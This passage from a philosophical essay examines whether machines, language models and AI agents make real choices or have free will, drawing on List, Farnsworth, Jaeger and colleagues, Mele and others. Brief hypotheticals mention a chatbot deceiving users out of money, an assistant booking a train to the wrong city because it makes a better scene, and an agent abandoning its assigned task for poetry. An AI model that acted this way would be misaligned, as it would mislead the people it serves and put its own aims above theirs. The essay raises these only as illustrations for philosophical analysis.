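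Tononi and colleagues would test the theory on our own brains, where we know there is experience, and then extend it to other systems. They point out that people can lose the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but few of the connections the theory requires, without losing consciousness. They also cite studies in which communication within the cortex broke down during dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit theories on which consciousness depends on what a system does, because the cerebellum does different work from the cortex and a sleeping cortex does different work from a waking one. The two kinds of theory differ on whether a computer that does everything a brain does would be conscious, and studies of brains don't cover that case.

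### Leaving consciousness out

List avoids this dispute by defining free will without mentioning consciousness. His three conditions describe a system from the outside, whereas consciousness is what it is like to be the system. He thinks free will and consciousness could each exist without the other. On his definition, a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, would have free will, while a passive machine that had experiences but controlled nothing would not.

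List accepts that people and other complex animals may well have both free will and consciousness. He separates the two mainly as a matter of method, because he prefers "thin" definitions that build in few assumptions, so that a theory of free will doesn't have to include a theory of consciousness. This lets us investigate whether an agent's goals control its actions without first finding out whether it has experiences, which nobody knows how to do for a machine.

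However, a thin definition doesn't show that choice is possible without consciousness. List says that to establish a necessary connection between the two, one would have to show that intentional agency itself requires consciousness. Searle would try to show this with the second premise of the simulation argument, arguing that a machine's state can't be a preference if the options mean nothing to it. The searching program's scores may be enough for a preference under List's undemanding definition of a desire. But if a preference has to matter to the one who has it, the scores aren't enough, and the thin definition leaves out what we were asking about.

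Tononi and colleagues criticise List too, but for a claim he doesn't make. They say he ties agency to how unpredictable our choices are at the level of beliefs and goals, and reply that unpredictability doesn't give us freedom of choice. List agrees that it doesn't, as his example of the drinks order shows.

### When the program writes about someone who chooses

Language models raise a further problem, because they can write about people who choose. Suppose a model writes a story in which Mara stops at a fork, thinks of her father, who died on the mountain pass, and takes the coast road. If a novelist had written this, we would say that Mara chooses the road only in the story. The novelist chose what Mara does, probably for different reasons. Mara wants to avoid the pass, while the novelist might want her to meet someone on the coast.

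The model may also select between ways of continuing the story. We saw that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and an alternative to it before writing a line of verse. If a model does something similar with "coast" and "pass", it has selected a word rather than a road, since there are no roads for it to take. So if anything chooses here, it is the model, and it chooses how to continue the text.

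The answer is less obvious when the character is the chatbot's own assistant. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. We can then say the character wants to help or believes it is Tuesday, without claiming that the underlying model wants or believes anything.

Shanahan and his co-authors give the example of twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person who plays honestly picks an object at the start. A chatbot can say that it has thought of something, answer every question consistently, and reveal at the end that it was a mouse. But if we regenerate the last answer, it may name a different small, soft object that also fits all the previous answers. They conclude that no object was ever chosen, although the character the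 model was playing claimed to have chosen one.

We can test whether a chatbot in a guessing game picked its object at the start by changing the questions. If it says "mouse" after one set of questions and "sock" after another, and both objects fit both sets of answers, the questions probably influenced what it named. Regenerating the answer to the same questions is less reliable, because if an engineer removes the randomness, the chatbot will say "mouse" every time, even if it settles on the mouse only at the end. If the chatbot writes "mouse" in a private note before the first question and keeps to it, something in the system picked an object at the start.

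The assistant can also have real options. If we give it access to a booking system, the text it produces can buy a train ticket. Shanahan and his co-authors similarly argue that someone who loses real money to a deceptive chatbot won't care that it was only playing a part. But as the sprinkler example showed, real effects don't turn a simulation into the real thing, so the purchase doesn't prove that the assistant chose to make it.

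List (2025) says that if a computer implements an agent with free will, the free will belongs to that agent and not to the physical computer, just as a person's free will doesn't belong to her brain. We can extend this idea to characters, though List doesn't discuss them. The model would then be part of what implements the assistant, and the assistant would choose the train. The assistant could be inactive between prompts, since List thinks an agent can go dormant, like a hibernating animal. If one model wrote both sides of a negotiation over a bicycle, it might implement two agents, a buyer and a seller.

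This makes agents very easy to create, unless we require more than a few consistent lines. List notes the objection that a language model may answer different users or prompts inconsistently, which counts against its having stable beliefs and goals. A seller who exists for ten lines gives us little evidence of either, and much less than an assistant that pursues the same goal through many conversations and changes of wording. Martela ascribes free will to the whole generative agent, whose memory and planning can help keep its goals stable. Keshet would say that neither the model nor the character makes a choice. Searle's argument and integrated information theory lead to the same conclusion, at least for language models that run on ordinary computers.

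Under List's standard, we can test whether the assistant's goal or the kind of text the model is continuing controls what the assistant does. Suppose a traveller needs to reach Leeds by noon, and the assistant books a train that arrives at 11:40. An engineer then adds a line to the prompt describing the conversation as a scene from a comedy, without changing the request or the timetable. If the assistant now books a train to the wrong city because that makes a better scene, the model is writing a character who wants to help, much as it wrote Mara. If the assistant still books the 11:40 arrival, and changes the booking only when the traveller's plans or the timetable change, we have some reason to say it chose the train.

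## Whether a machine's choices are its own

A critic could grant that a machine has options and compares where they lead, and still object that it never chooses for itself, because other people set its goals. If the assistant chose the 11:40 train, it did so for a traveller, because a company had trained it to serve travellers. Our searching program prefers winning positions because a programmer wrote a formula that scores them highly. Both resemble a bidder whom a collector sends to an auction to buy a certain painting if it costs less than £5,000. The bidder raises the paddle, but we would say that the collector chose the painting.

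### Making oneself

What would a machine need in order to have goals of its own? Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, gives a biologist's answer. He uses "robot" for any information-processing system that can act independently in the physical world, which includes living things, and he sets six conditions for free will:

1. There is a self, which for Farnsworth means that the agent produces and maintains itself.
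2. More than one option has some chance of happening.
3. Something inside the agent picks between the options, and not just at random.
4. The options come from a model of the agent itself, which it uses to calculate what each response would lead to.
5. The agent evaluates the options by a goal that it generates internally.
6. For "deep" free will, it has at least two levels of choice and goals, one nested inside the other.

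Farnsworth explains self-production with chemistry. Suppose a droplet contains two kinds of molecule, X and Y, which form from simpler molecules that drift in from outside. Each speeds up the reaction that makes the other. The droplet needs supplies, but its own parts make one another. A bacterium does the same with far more kinds of molecule.

A rover on Mars steers itself with nobody nearby, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and wrote its program, including its goal. Farnsworth therefore regards it as an extension of us, like a very sophisticated hammer. He thinks the rover and its human design team together seem to meet the first condition, but the rover alone doesn't.

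Farnsworth sees much less difficulty in the computing. His design for a "free-will machine" compares consequences much as McCarthy's greedy John does, but uses a model of itself to work them out. He thinks ordinary computers could do this and that a single living cell probably can't, although nobody has established this. Animals that can learn make themselves and also work out alternatives, whereas a bacterium makes itself but probably can't work out alternatives. A rover could work them out, but it doesn't make itself.

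The last condition is control over one's own aims. Farnsworth describes a bacterium that swims in search of sugar and tumbles for a set time when it has found enough. It pursues sugar but can't choose the settings that govern the search, so it has one level of control. It would have two if it had its own plan for adjusting them. A person who wants to drink a bottle of whisky, but thinks of the consequences and resists the desire, also has two. Farnsworth believes most or all vertebrates have two levels.

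Farnsworth thinks it matters whether an agent built its own body because he is answering the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody can be truly responsible for what they do unless they also made themselves what they are. But Farnsworth concedes that no agent, including a person, chooses its highest goal. Chance, natural selection or a designer supplies it. He also allows that an agent may not need to build itself physically to be self-determining.

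Self-production gives us a clear boundary between the agent and everything else, but it may not make the agent's goals its own. Suppose engineers build a colony of robots that makes all its own parts, repairs itself, and mines nickel for a company. Every generation keeps mining because the original engineers set that goal. The colony maintains itself, but the critic's objection that someone else set its goal is as strong as before. Farnsworth could reply that colonies that put nickel ahead of their own upkeep would die out, and the survivors would have upkeep as their highest goal. That would make them more like organisms, but they wouldn't have chosen this goal either.

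### Deciding what matters

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, also think that only living things have goals of their own, and they draw a stronger conclusion about algorithms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lives in a "large world", where countless things might matter and problems don't come ready defined. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already fixed what can count as a problem, an input or an action.
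2. Before a system can solve a problem by rules, something has to settle which features of the situation are relevant.
3. Rules can't settle this. A rule for finding what is relevant needs a defined set of candidates to search, and defining that set is the same problem again.
4. What is relevant to a system depends on its own goals, and only something that must keep producing itself or die has goals of its own.
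5. Organisms do find out what is relevant to them.
6. Therefore, no algorithm can completely capture how organisms do this, and algorithms and the machines that run them are not true agents.

The same surroundings can pose different problems to different creatures. A porpoise and a paramecium, which is a single cell, both live in water. The paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the thickness but has to deal with how water flows past its body.

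A chess program never has to work out what kind of problem it faces. If a fire alarm rings during a tournament, a human player realises that the game no longer matters, but the program keeps searching for its best move. An engineer could add a smoke detector and a rule for abandoning the game, but only if she anticipated fires. Jaeger and colleagues say that giving a program several ways of framing a problem, with rules for switching between them, only gives it one larger frame.

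Jaeger and colleagues' opponents, whom they call computationalists, hold that agency and thought are kinds of computation. A computationalist can answer that the regress, if it worked, would stop organisms too. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium avoids it because it inherited its responses, such as swimming towards food and away from poison, from ancestors that survived, so it never has to define a problem. But a program can also start from responses supplied by its programmers or its training. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that these came from outside, whereas the bacterium's came from its own ancestors' struggle to stay alive. That may be an important difference, but it is about where goals come from and doesn't show that rules can't find what is relevant.

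The regress is also related to the "frame problem", which goes back to McCarthy and Hayes. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, the problem is when to stop thinking. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, conceded that their own theory of relevance didn't solve Fodor's version, but said that their critics took the problem too seriously. A computationalist could similarly say that a creature doesn't need a guarantee that it has considered everything relevant, as long as it is right often enough to get by. Bacteria, for example, have no such guarantee, since there isn't always food where sugar is most concentrated.

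Language models make the dispute harder to settle by experiment. They can often pick out what matters in a rambling request, even though nobody listed the possibilities for them. Jaeger and colleagues hold that people still supply the frame in machine learning, though less directly, and they allow that an algorithm can mimic an organism's sense of what is relevant. So a machine's success at such tasks wouldn't count against their view.

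Mossio and colleagues showed mathematically in 2009 that a standard formal language for computation can simulate a well-known model of a self-producing organism. Jaeger and colleagues reply that the simulation only performs a self-referring calculation, while the parts of a real cell have to build one another. They are right, but their reply shifts the argument from what algorithms can compute to what bodies are made of and have at stake.

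The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that only a system that can perish has goals of its own. The claim has some appeal, because poison is bad for a bacterium, while nothing seems to be good or bad for a chess program. But a prisoner who starves herself to death in protest seems to make a choice that is as much her own as any could be, and it goes against survival, the goal that is supposed to underlie all the others. Jaeger and colleagues call staying alive only a "lower bound" on what is good for an organism, and acknowledge that nobody fully understands how other values are connected to it. If people can acquire goals that don't serve their survival, we need a further argument to show that a machine can't have goals of its own unless it has its survival to look after.

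### Diana's plan

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case that puts a human being in the machine's position. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She calculates that a particular fertilised egg would grow into a man who would bring it about, so she assembles that egg atom by atom inside a woman. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, self-controlled and good at weighing reasons. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully about what to do and does what Diana planned.

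An incompatibilist can use Ernie as follows:

1. Ernie doesn't act freely, because of the way Diana made him.
2. In a deterministic world, nothing that matters to freedom distinguishes Ernie's origin from anybody else's.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic world acts freely.

Mele doesn't commit to this conclusion. We can apply the argument to machines by replacing its second step with the claim that a programmed machine is no freer than Ernie, since its designers also arranged in advance what it would pursue.

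Many compatibilists reject the first step, because Ernie has every ability they require for freedom. The step is also less plausible if we ask only whether Ernie chooses. He considered his alternatives, and he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different. We would naturally say that Diana arranged for him to choose as he did, which implies that he made a choice. Someone could accept this and still think that he isn't free or doesn't deserve blame, and could think the same of a machine.

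If Ernie isn't free because something outside him gave him his goals, it is hard to see how anyone could be free. Evolution made us like sugar and fear falling, and most of us got our manners and our first ideas of right and wrong from our parents. If people were responsible only when they had controlled the whole process that formed their character, nobody would be responsible for anything. List points out that judges don't require such control when they hold someone responsible for a crime.

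A critic of machine freedom can reply that Diana meant Ernie to do what he did, whereas evolution has no plans and nobody intended our taste for sugar. But suppose an identical egg had formed by chance. The man who grew from it would have had the same thoughts and done the same thing for the same reasons. The critic has to say that he would be free and Ernie isn't, although they are exactly alike inside. This isn't absurd, since a perfect forgery differs from a real banknote only in where it came from. But a banknote's origin matters because people agreed that only one bank may issue them, and we would need a comparable reason why origin matters to choosing.

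A designer's intention can't by itself stop a choice from being the agent's own. Suppose parents bring up their daughter to keep her promises. When she keeps one thirty years later to her own disadvantage, we still think it was her choice. Ernie's choice may seem less his own because Diana fixed one particular act in advance. Most machines are more like the daughter in this respect. The programmer of our searching program wanted it to win, but she never planned for it to play A in this position.

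In another respect, artificial agents are worse off than Ernie. Diana left him alone after making him, but a company can retrain its model whenever it dislikes what the model does. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the results, but a weaker reason to deny that the model chose. If the company doesn't step in, the model weighs its options just as it would have if nobody could retrain it.

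List compares AI systems with corporations, which also get their first goals from other people. He quotes the philosopher Kendy Hess, who answers the charge that corporations are "effectively puppets" by arguing that they act from their own motives and respond to reasons through their own procedures. For example, the founder of an umbrella company doesn't decide, forty years later, whether it should open a shop in Leeds. A critic can object that the people who now run the company make that decision and have goals of their own, while a machine may have no such people inside it.

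### Working through the night

The philosopher Sven Nyholm objected in 2018 to the idea that AI systems act independently of people. As List quotes him, these systems collaborate with humans, who "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. A self-driving car, for example, does not set off until somebody gives it a destination.

List answers that a system has free will whenever it is in a phase of making choices, even if it needs a prompt to start one. He also imagines machines with much longer choice-making phases, such as a military drone that watches a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance, or a robotic pet that takes initiatives to seek its owner's company. For List, the capacity to take initiatives varies with how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

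AI agents of 2025 and 2026 can work for hours without new instructions, so we no longer need imaginary cases. Suppose an engineer asks one on Friday evening to make a website load faster, then goes home. The agent tests the database as a possible cause and finds nothing wrong. It then finds that the images are too large and compresses them. This makes the photographs look worse, so it undoes the change and tries another format. Nyholm is right that a person initiates this work, but the engineer supervises it only by reading the log the next morning, and manages it only through limits she set beforehand, such as which files the agent could change.

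How much the instruction left open matters more than how many hours the agent worked. A program could calculate digits of pi for a year without new instructions and make no more choices than it did on its first day. If the collector had told the bidder to find something cheerful for the hall, we would say the bidder chose the painting, even though the collector sent her and paid for it. The agent working on the website is more like this second bidder. List therefore seems right that a system can make a choice even though somebody else started it.

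Part of Nyholm's objection still holds. The bidder took the job for reasons of her own, perhaps because she needed the money, and she could have refused it. The website agent has no comparable reason for taking on the task, unless its training gave it a standing goal of being useful, in which case the reason came from its makers. Working all night doesn't change this. It also doesn't help the agent meet Farnsworth's first condition, since people still supply its electricity and replace its broken parts.

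### Changing one's own goals

The bidder could also come to think that buying art for rich people is a waste of her life. The critics of List who place "strong free will" above functional autonomy say it requires the power to revise one's ultimate goals, which no current AI system has. Farnsworth instead counts levels of decision-making. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the fastest route. An improved version also decides whether to aim for speed or for fewer breakages, based on which aim has led to fewer complaints. An engineer could add a third level that decides whether complaints or repeat orders are the better measure of success, but she would have to give it a standard for making that decision.

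Each level gives the robot more control over what it pursues, but the highest standard always comes from somewhere else. The self-tuning controller owned its pushes to some degree for a similar reason. Farnsworth calls the number of levels "will-nestedness" and presumes that humans have the most. Under his rules, the robot's levels count only if it also produces itself.

If Farnsworth is right, nobody can revise an ultimate goal for a reason, because the reason would have to be something that mattered more to them than the goal. Suppose a man gives up trying to get rich because his work is making his children miserable. Then their happiness already mattered more to him than money, so getting rich wasn't his ultimate goal.

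The critics can avoid this by denying that goals form a hierarchy with one at the top. The man might give up some of his ambition for his children's sake, and years later become stricter with them because of what he has learned about honesty through his work. He can judge each goal by the others without giving any of them permanent priority. Jaeger and colleagues describe organisms in a similar way, with goals, actions and opportunities that keep changing one another.

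A program could imitate this with three goals, adjusting the weight of each according to how well it is doing on the other two. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably object that the rule for adjusting the weights is a fixed frame. But the man also didn't choose the brain processes that change what he cares about. The program and the man may differ greatly in how many of their goals they can question and how well, but this looks like a difference of degree.

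The ability to revise goals is also a poor test of whether a system chooses at all. A heating timer changes a goal when it lowers the target temperature at night, but it chooses nothing. A mother who could never stop caring about her son still chooses his school. The ability to revise goals is more useful for judging how far an agent's choices are its own, provided that the agent makes the changes itself and for reasons.

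It's hard to tell from commercial products whether machines could have this power, because companies have good reasons not to build it. In *Robots That Have Free Will*, Parisi contrasts humanoid robots, which must do what we want, with robots for studying human beings, which must have free will because human beings have it. Commercial agents are like the first kind. If the website agent decided that poetry was more worthwhile than compressing images, its makers would treat this as a fault and correct it.
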